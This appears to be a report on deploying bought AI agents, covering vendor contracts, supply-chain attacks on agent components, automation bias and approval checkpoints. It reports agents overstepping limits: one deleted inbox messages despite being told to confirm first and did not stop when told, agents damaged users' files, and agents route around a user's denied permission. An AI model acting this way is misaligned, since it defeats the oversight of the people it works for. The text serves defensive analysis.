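A hosted agent can change without the deployer doing anything. The model developer may replace the model, the system provider may rewrite the instructions, or the parcel service may start returning dates in a different format. Suppose an update makes the refund agent treat "arrived late" as a kind of damage, and the share of orders it refunds rises from 3% to 4%. Each refund looks ordinary, so the retailer may not notice for weeks. Even then, it may not know about the update, and the old version may no longer be available for comparison.

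Vendors also withdraw products. Under OpenAI's current terms, either the company or the user who created a customised version of ChatGPT can remove it at any time without notice. Some buyers get better terms. In a version of its agreement that the US General Services Administration approved in April 2026, OpenAI gives customers a right to terminate in connection with updates, except updates to beta features, and a partial refund if it discontinues a service they have paid for. The termination right is useful, but it doesn't let customers keep using the version that worked for them.

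Nearly all the agents in the index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so one change by a model developer can affect many products at once. Nine of the 30 let customers choose between model providers. This makes it easier to leave a provider, but a new model changes the agent and needs testing.

### What the contract covers

Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, the customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and must provide suitable oversight. The customer is also responsible for the agent's actions, including any transactions it makes. Customers use third-party apps at their own risk, because OpenAI neither develops nor verifies them.

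OpenAI gives business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover third-party claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. There are exceptions, such as output that the customer has modified or combined with another company's product, and beta services are not covered. The indemnity would not help the retailer with the four hundred refunds sent to the wrong bank accounts, because that error did not involve intellectual property.

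OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an undated and apparently older agreement, limit each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If the retailer pays $2,000 a month, the cap is $24,000. If the misdirected refunds average $150, they total $60,000, so under the cap the retailer would lose at least $36,000 even if OpenAI were clearly at fault. The terms also generally exclude lost profits, so the retailer could not claim for customers who went elsewhere.

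The cap does not apply to indemnities, which can leave the customer more exposed than OpenAI. The customer must cover third-party claims against OpenAI that relate to applications the customer built on OpenAI's service. If shoppers sued OpenAI over a refund agent the retailer had built, the retailer might have to pay without limit. Bennett Jones' *The Hidden Hazards of Vendor AI Terms and Conditions* describes this as a common pattern, in which the vendor's cap rarely exceeds the contract's value and the customer often has no cap.

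Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from TermScout, a contract certification company, to compare AI vendors' contracts with those for other software that companies rent online.

| Term | AI vendors | Other rented software |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's liability is capped | 88% | 81% |
| Customer's liability is capped | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
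| Vendor commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor claims rights to use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Mack gives no date or sample size, so small differences may mean little. Liability caps are nearly as common in ordinary software contracts, so a cap is not a sign that an AI vendor is unusually evasive. AI vendors and ordinary software vendors differ more in what they promise about the product. A customer that wants compensation usually has to show that the vendor broke a promise, which is difficult if the vendor made hardly any. OpenAI's older terms are better than most because they include a warranty that the service will match its documentation.

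Standard terms may not give the customer a right to audit the vendor. The security section of those older terms commits OpenAI to review its own security programme periodically, but does not mention reviews by customers. A large bank might negotiate a right to audit, but a small retailer that accepts the terms online probably can't, and would have to rely on certificates and what the vendor chooses to disclose.

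### The scheduling component and other ways in

Third-party components also create security risks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation whose agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company. Nobody thoroughly reviews what access the component needs, and it gets broad access when the system starts. An attacker later compromises the component.

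The system checked permissions once and stored the result, so the agent can still use account-management functions that should require a new check for each request. The organisation has also failed to separate the support agent from the billing and refund agents, so the attacker moves on to them, reaches customer data and manipulates payments.

The component's supplier may be to blame for the original weakness, but the organisation chose the broad access, the single permission check and the lack of separation. A tool that books appointments probably needs only a calendar and a customer's name and phone number. If it had had access to nothing else, the attacker would have obtained only a list of appointments. The employee who installed the scheduling tool may not have realised that installing it also affected who could issue refunds.

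Another component risk the agencies list is squatting, in which attackers publish a malicious tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one. A developer in a hurry could install the imitation. So could an agent that selects its own tools, because agents rely on tools' descriptions and more often choose tools that are described persuasively. A buyer should therefore get a component's exact name and source from its supplier, not from a search.

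A legitimate component may also be insecure, or someone may configure it badly, for example by leaving on a default setting that lets the agent edit customer records when it only needs to read them. Users and systems can send requests to the wrong place, such as the live payment service instead of the test copy. Some tools and agents load new software packages while they run, so they may run code that the buyer hasn't reviewed. Buyers should ask whether a component does this and whether they can turn that feature off.

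### Controls, and what they leave uncovered

IMDA advises deployers to settle in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. A guide in the National Law Review recommends asking for an indemnity that extends to the vendor's subcontractors, a cap set at a multiple of the fees, and help from the vendor if a regulator investigates. If the vendor refuses to cover inaccurate output, the buyer can use the refusal to negotiate for error detection or human review. Even a generous contract only compensates the buyer after the damage is done, and the vendor may be unable to pay. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* reports that insurers limited or excluded AI losses in 2025 and 2026, and questions how much an indemnity is worth without insurance behind it.

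Buyers can also demand disclosure. IMDA suggests asking about an agent's capabilities and how it handles data. Given what the index found, a buyer should ask for tests of the agent and not accept a report on the model instead. The answers won't cover the buyer's own set-up. A vendor can test whether its agent follows a returns policy, but not whether the retailer has an old customer table. The test results may also be out of date after the next update. Asking still has some value, because a record of the checks can help later. Mayer Brown's *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that documents written after an incident are less persuasive to investigators.

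Technical limits depend less on the vendor's honesty. IMDA recommends asking for scoped keys (credentials that work only for certain functions), a separate identity for each agent, and logs of its tool calls. A key that allows refunds only to the card used for the purchase would have stopped the four hundred payments to the wrong bank accounts. It would not stop the agent from refunding a customer who had returned nothing, because the key allows that payment.

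A log of tool calls would show the retailer when the agent paid and how much, but not necessarily why. The log may also be misleading after an attack. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took the actions.

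The agencies recommend a registry of trusted third-party components and an allow list that restricts agents to approved versions of approved tools. This is a good defence against look-alike tools, but a weaker one against a legitimate tool that an attacker compromises after approval, as in the scheduling scenario. The supplier of a hosted tool may also change what the tool does without changing its name or version. The agencies say organisations should verify the approved versions regularly, which requires somebody with the time and skill.

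The agencies also refer buyers to US guidance on software bills of materials, which list the components inside a piece of software. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used library, a buyer with such a list can check within minutes whether its agent contains that library. But the list doesn't show how the agent will behave, and a list compiled before release may omit packages that the agent loads while running.

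IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events will trigger a review, such as model updates, modified tools, new legal requirements or a drop in performance. A small change to a prompt might need only a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy could need a full one. In a case study for IMDA, PwC Singapore said the team that builds its report-drafting agents also watches for model changes and manages the updates, so employees who use the agents do not have to.

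The retailer could keep a hundred old refund requests with known correct answers and run them after each update. If some of them involved late parcels, it would notice if the agent had started to treat late parcels as damaged ones. This works best if the vendor announces updates in advance and lets the retailer test them first. If the vendor does neither, the retailer could run the requests every night, but it might find a problem only after a day of wrong refunds. The agencies also recommend having a way to return to an earlier version, but with a hosted agent, perhaps only the vendor can do that.

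A deployer that cannot get the information or features it needs can give the agent less to do. IMDA suggests choosing another supplier, building the agent in-house or restricting its access to sensitive data. The retailer might let the bought agent read orders and draft refunds but have its own software make the payments. This limits the damage from failures nobody predicted, but the retailer gives up some of the savings it bought the agent for.

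### How MSD and GovTech restrict vendors' products

By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD requires agents that come with rented software to stay inside that software's own ecosystem, according to its case study for IMDA. For example, a sales platform's agent could work with the records on that platform but could not access MSD's finance system. MSD reasons that vendors test their agents within their own products, but that actions across several platforms may not have been thoroughly tested and the standards for connecting them are still immature.

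The rule is easy to explain to 75,000 employees and does not require MSD to understand how each vendor's agent works. It would also have contained the attack in the scheduling scenario, if billing and refunds were on another platform. But an agent can still do harm inside its own platform, for example by deleting sales records. The rule also prevents agents from doing tasks that need several systems, which may be the ones where they would save the most work.

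GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave its own staff access to coding assistants with agent features in stages. It introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, staff could use the assistants only on lower-risk systems and could not connect them to external tools through the Model Context Protocol. GovTech meanwhile set up central logging and tested a process for connecting to approved servers from an isolated environment.

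The second phase was starting when IMDA published the case study in May 2026. GovTech planned to extend the assistants to developers in other agencies, and later to vendors and contractors. Its own developers would get the approved connectors before the rest of government, first for the design tool Figma and then for others such as GitLab, depending on demand and risk.

GovTech also changed the process because developers found it cumbersome. It replaced the special environments on their computers with the isolation features built into the coding tools and a Cloudflare-managed connection service where available. This probably made developers more willing to use the approved route. The change also makes GovTech rely partly on vendors for the controls that limit other vendors' tools, so an update to one of those products could weaken a control without GovTech deciding to do so.

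Both accounts are self-reported, and neither organisation gives figures for incidents, blocked actions or exceptions. The accounts show that large organisations consider these restrictions workable, but not how much harm the restrictions prevented.

### Who should carry the risk

The best argument for leaving most of the risk with deployers is that they decide what the agent is used for. A vendor that charges $2,000 a month may not know whether its agent is handling $50 refunds or $5 million in supplier payments. If it had to cover every loss, it would raise its prices for everyone, and cautious customers would subsidise reckless ones. The deployer also sets the permissions and approval thresholds, and can keep the agent away from anything too valuable to risk. According to Mack, vendors also argue that rigid warranties are hard to apply to a product whose output is probabilistic.

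Vendors, however, know far more than the retailer about how the agent works. They can see failures across many customers, while the retailer sees only its own, and they can fix a fault once for everybody. A vendor that does not pay for failures also has less reason to look for them or publish what it finds. Buyers then can't compare products on safety, so a vendor gains little from careful testing. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that policymakers may need to make reporting mandatory. Under the present terms, the retailer's head of customer operations may have to answer for a model she cannot inspect and an update nobody told her about.

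It seems fairest to put each loss on the party that could most easily have prevented it. In the scheduling scenario, that party is mostly the deployer, which gave a calendar tool far too much access. If a vendor changes the model overnight and refunds go wrong the next morning, that party is the vendor. Mack proposes a similar approach, in which liability depends partly on how much control the AI had and what the customer contributed. Courts and regulators may still hold the deployer responsible towards its own customers, as a later section explains, but the deployer could then recover the money from the vendor.

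This solution requires the parties to know what caused the loss, and the evidence may be in the vendor's logs. A retailer with a $1 million cap but no access to those logs might never be able to show that the vendor was at fault. If it can win only one concession, it should probably ask for notice of updates and access to the logs rather than a higher cap.

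## Why people approve wrong actions: automation bias

A retailer that cannot inspect its vendor's refund agent can still have a clerk approve each refund before it is paid. This protects the retailer only if the clerk rejects incorrect refunds. She may fail to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system. People with this bias also discount information that contradicts the system, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For example, the clerk may approve a refund because the agent is usually right, even though the order record beside the agent's proposal shows that the customer never sent the shoes back.

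IMDA says automation bias has become a bigger concern as agents have become more capable. This makes sense because people have better reason to trust a more capable agent and fewer mistakes to learn from.

### Other reasons for approving a wrong action

The clerk may instead have alert fatigue, the loss of attention caused by the number of alerts or approval requests. Even someone who distrusts the agent can stop reading by the three-hundredth request. People behaved like this long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies from 2010 and 2012, which found that few users pay attention to or understand permission screens when installing software, and that people accept with little thought consent notices that look like familiar boilerplate.

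A person who approves a wrong action may also lack the expertise to spot the mistake, or she may be right to rely on an agent that makes fewer mistakes than she does.

| Reason | Why the clerk approves a wrong refund | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | She assumes the agent has checked | She catches the same mistake when she thinks a colleague made it |
| Alert fatigue | It is her three-hundredth request today | She catches it in the morning and misses it in the afternoon, whoever proposed it |
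| Lack of expertise | She doesn't know that customers can't return sale items | She misses it even with plenty of time and no proposal to follow |
| Justified reliance | The agent is better at this than she is, and nothing about the case looks odd | Her own decisions would be wrong more often than the agent's |

Justified reliance is the easiest of these to mistake for bias. Suppose the clerk alone decides 90% of refunds correctly and the agent decides 98% correctly. If she approves everything the agent proposes, she approves 20 wrong decisions in every thousand, but overriding it whenever she disagrees would leave 100 wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), who studied how tutors and novices used AI advice, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect suggestions and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. By that definition the clerk over-relied 20 times, although approving everything was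 better than following her own judgement. Showing that she was biased would require evidence that she ignored information she could have used, such as the record of the missing shoes.

In practice the causes overlap. A tired clerk has more reason to assume the agent has checked, and a clerk who doesn't know the returns policy has little choice but to assume it.

### Wrong proposals and missing warnings

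The concept of automation bias comes from research on aviation and other automated systems. In 1997 the psychologists Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (not using it when it would have helped). Two years later, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed, these participants did worse than participants without one. They missed events the aid did not flag (errors of omission) and followed its advice even when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it (errors of commission).

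Either error could have let through the $8,000 payment to Harlow's old bank account. A finance clerk makes an error of commission by approving the old account when the agent proposes it, even though the invoice on the same screen shows the new one. Alternatively, the agent might flag unusual invoices for the clerk and pay the rest. The clerk then makes an error of omission by never looking at Harlow's invoice, which has no flag.

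Errors of commission can closely follow bad advice. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images made up of dark and light cells. Some participants had help from an AI that gave wrong advice on images with a 40/60 split. They made errors on those images and almost none on the others. The task was easy, so fatigue and lack of expertise are not plausible explanations.

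Knowing that a system sometimes makes mistakes is not enough to stop people from approving them. In a later experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 81.6% of participants who had received no warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results. Participants who followed its bad advice more readily also found it more helpful.

Errors of commission are easier to study, because a researcher only has to plant a wrong suggestion and see who accepts it. But errors of omission become more important as deployers raise their approval thresholds. A clerk who must approve only refunds above $200 isn't asked about smaller ones, and depends on the agent or another system to alert her if they go wrong.

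### How a better agent can let more mistakes through

Automation bias can cancel out an improvement in the agent. In an invented example, a company's agent takes 1,000 actions a week, of which 1% are faulty. An attentive reviewer catches 90% of the faults, so 1 of the 10 faulty actions gets through. The company then buys a better agent, with only 0.2% of its actions faulty. After months without seeing much go wrong, the reviewer catches only 30% of the faults, so 1.4 of the 2 faulty actions get through each week on average.

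The number of faulty actions that get approved is the number of actions, times the share that are faulty, times the share of faults the reviewer misses. The better agent cut the share of faulty actions to a fifth of what it was, but the reviewer's miss rate rose sevenfold, from 10% to 70%. If the reviewer had still caught half the faults, 1 faulty action would have been approved, the same as before.

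The reviewer also catches far fewer faults per hour. Checking 1,000 actions at 30 seconds each takes a little over eight hours. The reviewer stops one fault for about every 55 minutes of work with the first agent, and one for nearly every 14 hours with the second. The company might reasonably conclude that the reviewer should spend the time on something else, particularly if the faults are easy to fix. But it would be wrong to assume that the better agent and the same reviewer are together safer than before.

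The example assumes that the reviewer's catch rate falls that far, but the evidence on whether a system's good performance makes people careless is mixed. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found stronger automation bias after an algorithm had performed well. It also cites work that found people avoided algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms were better than people overall. The paper also reports an experiment that tested the idea directly.

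### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Each participant saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and judged whether the figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each was correct. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves to control the mistakes. They randomly varied whether the first three answers were all right or all wrong, whether participants who rejected an answer had to type in the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus. They scored participants on the other seven tables.

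People who had just seen the AI get its first three answers right were about as likely to catch its later mistakes as people who had seen it get all three wrong. This counts against the idea that a good start is enough to make reviewers complacent. It is weaker evidence about a clerk who has watched an agent get things right for six months. The AI was also wrong on four of the seven scored tables, so participants saw mistakes often, whereas the clerk might see one a week.

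The extra effort of typing in the correct figure made participants reject fewer of the AI's answers, including fewer of the wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as evidence that people prefer mental shortcuts. But participants who had to type in the figure also rejected fewer correct answers, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Accuracy was unchanged in a statistical model that allowed for other differences between participants.

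Neither figure is impressive, since somebody who rejected every answer would have scored 57%. Much of the difficulty came from lack of expertise. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. On one table, from BlackBerry, only 21% of participants accepted the AI's correct figure, which over-trust can't explain.

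People's attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics caught more of the AI's mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct answers. Fewer than half the participants completed the attitude survey. Researchers also can't assign attitudes at random, so some other trait that goes with scepticism may make people careful. The bonus had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small and most people had little chance of winning it.

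The experiment had no group that worked without an AI's answers, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway.

### Teachers and the AI's marks

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. It tests automation bias more directly by comparing advice labelled as an AI's with identical advice labelled as a person's. Each teacher saw one student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, supposedly by an AI or a colleague, and then entered the mark they thought it deserved. A list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed mark was too lenient.

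The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left a harsh mark unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Proposed mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI's label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they thought the marks came from an AI. The paper's main estimate is that the remaining gap was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. Without these adjustments, the difference in averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. Both figures fall within the estimate's margin of error, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

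For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference. If teachers trusted AI more than people, they should have deferred to it in both cases. Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people read strictness as competence and do not give a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt. The estimate for lenient marks is imprecise, but a test of both cases together did find a difference between them. If the same is true of refunds, a clerk might be more likely to let an agent's wrong refusal stand than its wrong payment, and the customers wrongly refused would be the ones to notice the mistake. This is a guess, since the experiment did not involve refunds.

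The AI label also accounts for only a small part of the problem. When the harsh mark had a colleague's name on it, teachers still gave marks 1.38 points from the fair one on average, even though they had the list of correct answers. The AI label added another 0.2 or 0.3 points. People seem to stay close to the first mark they see, whoever gave it, so replacing the agent with a human assistant would leave most of the gap.

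Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers what they thought of the grader to find out why the label mattered. They conclude that teachers saw the harsh AI as more competent. But they also report that teachers rated AI graders below human ones in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise, and the researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive.

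According to Monash's article, younger, better qualified and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. These comparisons need caution, according to the paper itself, because the margins of error for some groups overlap. Choosing a company's reviewers on this basis would be premature.

The teachers were also checking only one exercise in a survey, without a real student or a pile of other work. In real work, tiredness could make them defer more, and a real student's grade might make them more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected earlier experiments, of which nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Researchers who gave experts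 a realistic task from their own field found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. Some of what researchers record as automation bias may be people hurrying through a job that doesn't matter to them. Goulas and colleagues' results suggest that experts can show the bias too, but the effect they found was modest.

### Approving actions instead of answers

In most of these experiments, people had to check an answer, and the information they needed was on the same screen. Someone supervising an agent often has to approve an action, and the request may not show what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes this as a new problem that adds to the existing ones with consent screens. For example, a clerk might allow an agent to read the customer list on Monday and to email a file to a supplier on Tuesday. Both requests look routine, and she can't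 see from either one that the file contains the list.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes an agent that asks to run "python3 setup.py", a common command for installing software. A user who approves this allows whatever code is in that file, but the request does not show the code. The paper analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, in many cases to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge. Some reports involved both. The reports cover only cases where an agent damaged files, so they don't measure how often review works.

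Even people who make an effort may check the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw agents' work, some of which contained defects that produced no visible error. Participants ran tests and inspected the results, but their tests could not have exposed the defects, and they sometimes misread the evidence they produced. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects much more often in some than in others. A manager watching them would have seen diligent reviewers. This differs from automation bias as Skitka and colleagues described it, because the participants looked for evidence but stopped too early.

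Rejecting an action can also be more trouble than rejecting an answer. The work stops, and the reviewer may have to explain what to do instead. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents are designed to look for another way to do the task after someone denies permission, so a refusal may lead to another request. Beck and colleagues found that just having to type in a number made people reject fewer answers. Having to restart a half-finished job probably has at least as much effect.

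Overseeing an agent isn't always worse than doing the work oneself. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks on sample websites alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. They were not told that the study was testing whether they would fall for manipulative designs. When overseeing, they watched a playback of the agent's steps, and letting it run counted as approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises the result as mixed, since oversight helped people avoid the manipulative designs but also added mental effort and narrowed their attention.

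### What users of coding agents do

Software developers have supervised agents for longer than most other workers, and the companies that sell coding agents can record what developers approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval before starting work.

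Many users also set up their agents to ask for approval less often. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that automatically allows certain commands, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

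Anthropic also reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

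Both alert fatigue and automation bias would produce that decline, and the experiment can't separate them. Fifty harmless requests tire testers and also give them reason to believe that the agent is safe. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so testers who saw it late may have differed from the others, for example in how quickly they worked. The 17% is harder to explain by either cause, because the testers had not yet had much time to become tired or trusting. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared, since the code was not theirs and nothing they valued was at risk.

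Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual, but a developer who could lose a week of her own work might read more closely than they did. The result is alarming enough to justify a company testing its own reviewers, whose catch rate may differ from 13.6%.

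Earlier figures from Anthropic, reported by The Decoder, suggest that experienced users keep paying attention to the agent even as they give it more autonomy. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They appear to be moving from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight, approving fewer steps in advance and stepping in when something looks wrong. This can be a sensible use of attention when mistakes are reversible, but it is riskier when the agent can delete a database before anyone can interrupt.

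Developers report similar behavior. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers are evidently willing to check an agent's work, but they focus on the code, which may not show that the agent ran a command that deleted files or read a password.

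Surveyed developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This is the opposite of what we would expect if careless approval came from ignorance of the risks. Perhaps people who use agents heavily hear about more incidents and also face more approval requests. The survey data are not enough to test this, and they come from volunteers describing their own behavior. The researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 responses, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

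### Why a high approval rate does not prove bias

Anthropic says that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are clicking through by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone doesn't show it, because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 requests, of which 2 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 998, an approval rate of 99.8%, while a reviewer who approves everything would have a rate of 100%. That difference would be hard to notice in a monthly report. A developer who approves 97% has rejected 30 requests, but those may include both dangerous ones or neither. She may have rejected 30 harmless commands because she preferred to do the job another way.

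The higher rejection rate for plans has the same weakness. It shows that users don't approve everything the agent proposes. But a plan for a week's work gives people much more to disagree with, including matters of taste, than a request to list the files in a folder, so users might reject more plans even if they give both the attention they deserve.

Repeated approvals are also poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that treats a hundred past approvals as a preference, and stops asking, could permanently allow actions that the user only approved in a hurry.

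To measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, a company has to know which requests were wrong, for example by planting some, as Anthropic did. The catch rate doesn't explain why reviewers miss the rest. To test whether automation bias is responsible, the company would also need to show some reviewers the same requests under a colleague's name, as Goulas and colleagues did with marks, or have them decide without seeing a proposal. To measure the effect of fatigue, it could vary how many requests people handle before the planted one, while keeping the agent's record of mistakes the same.

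What the company should change depends on why clerks approve wrong refunds. If they do it because the screen doesn't show whether the customer returned the shoes, teaching them to distrust the agent will make them reject more correct refunds, and they still won't know which customers kept the shoes.

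## Making human approval a real check

An approval checkpoint is a point in a workflow where an agent must stop until a person approves. A clerk who approves refunds will catch more wrong ones if the risky refunds reach her, her screen shows what she needs, refusing is easy and she has enough time. The company controls all these conditions and can test whether she is catching any wrong refunds.

Software has to enforce the checkpoint, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

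### Choosing which actions need approval

IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or atypical, and for any others the user chooses. High-stakes actions include editing sensitive data and making final decisions in healthcare or law. Payments, permanent deletions and sent messages are irreversible. An action is atypical if, for example, the agent opens a database outside its job or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. A user might also want to approve any purchase above a certain amount.

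A company can list most high-stakes and irreversible actions in advance. Atypical actions are harder to identify, because they have to be compared with what is normal, and a new agent has no history.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. They also include system resets and outgoing network traffic among the actions that need approval, and recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Otherwise an agent, or an attacker who controls it, could erase the evidence of an earlier mistake.

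*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to apply such rules. Software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. A retailer could forbid its refund agent from editing bank details, let it look up orders freely, and require approval for refunds above $200.

This works only if the software puts each action in the right category. Yan had a language model read the names, descriptions and input formats of 120 tools and label each tool by what it could do, such as spend money or delete something. In a simulation that banned one category at a time, the software let through 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking a person whenever the model was unsure reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.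 A company with a few dozen tools could have its staff label them instead.

### Letting users write the rules

Yan also tested whether people protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Some participants were asked to approve every action, some were asked only about actions a model selected, and some wrote four standing rules, each "allow", "ask" or "never".

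| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval requests per person | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| A model decides when to ask | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 40% | 11 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The people who wrote rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Yan's experiment doesn't explain the difference, but perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk.

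Yan's results call for some caution because some later recruits were assigned only to the group that wrote rules, so the groups were not fully random, and participants had no money or data of their own at stake. At least 84% of each group also let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, so unrequested actions are not always unwanted. Still, a company should probably let users add to its list of checkpoints but not replace it.

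### What the request shows

IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short, without long logs, but to make the risk clear and perhaps include a confidence score. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user can undo the action.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, adds a plain-language explanation to complex commands. In an example from Tencent's case study for IMDA, the agent proposes a line of code that copies a database. It explains that it will make a full backup, compress it and save it in a certain folder, and that the original will not change because this is "a read-only operation". The explanation is much easier to understand than the command. But the command also creates a second copy of all the data, and a developer who sees "read-only" may not ask who can open the folder.

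An explanation may make people more likely to accept a proposal without making them better at judging it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This makes sense, because an explanation is usually an argument for the proposal.

Clear descriptions aren't enough either. Everyone in Yan's experiment saw a plain description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved, but many approved unrequested actions anyway. The experiment had no comparison group without descriptions, so they may still have helped.

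Evidence a reviewer can check is probably more useful than an explanation. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that tests agents on real research tasks, such as working out when a walking fly's legs are on the ground. The lead researcher starts with a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the lines don't, something has gone wrong. The researcher can judge the graph in seconds without trusting the agent's account, but it does not catch every error. For example, an agent can attach every label to the wrong video frame and still produce a plausible graph.

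For a refund, the equivalent might be the line "no return parcel scanned", taken directly from the warehouse system. For Harlow's invoice, the screen could show the account number on the invoice beside the one the agent proposes to pay.

### What the reviewer has to do

IMDA suggests matching the form of the reviewer's response to the decision. A yes or no is enough for database access. For a plan, letting the reviewer make edits before the agent starts may be more productive. For high-risk actions, the company can require the reviewer to justify the approval or rejection in writing.

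Both approving and rejecting should require a justification. A form that appears only after "reject" will probably produce more approvals, as the typing requirement did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. A better design would let the clerk reject with one click and leave the correction to someone else or make it later.

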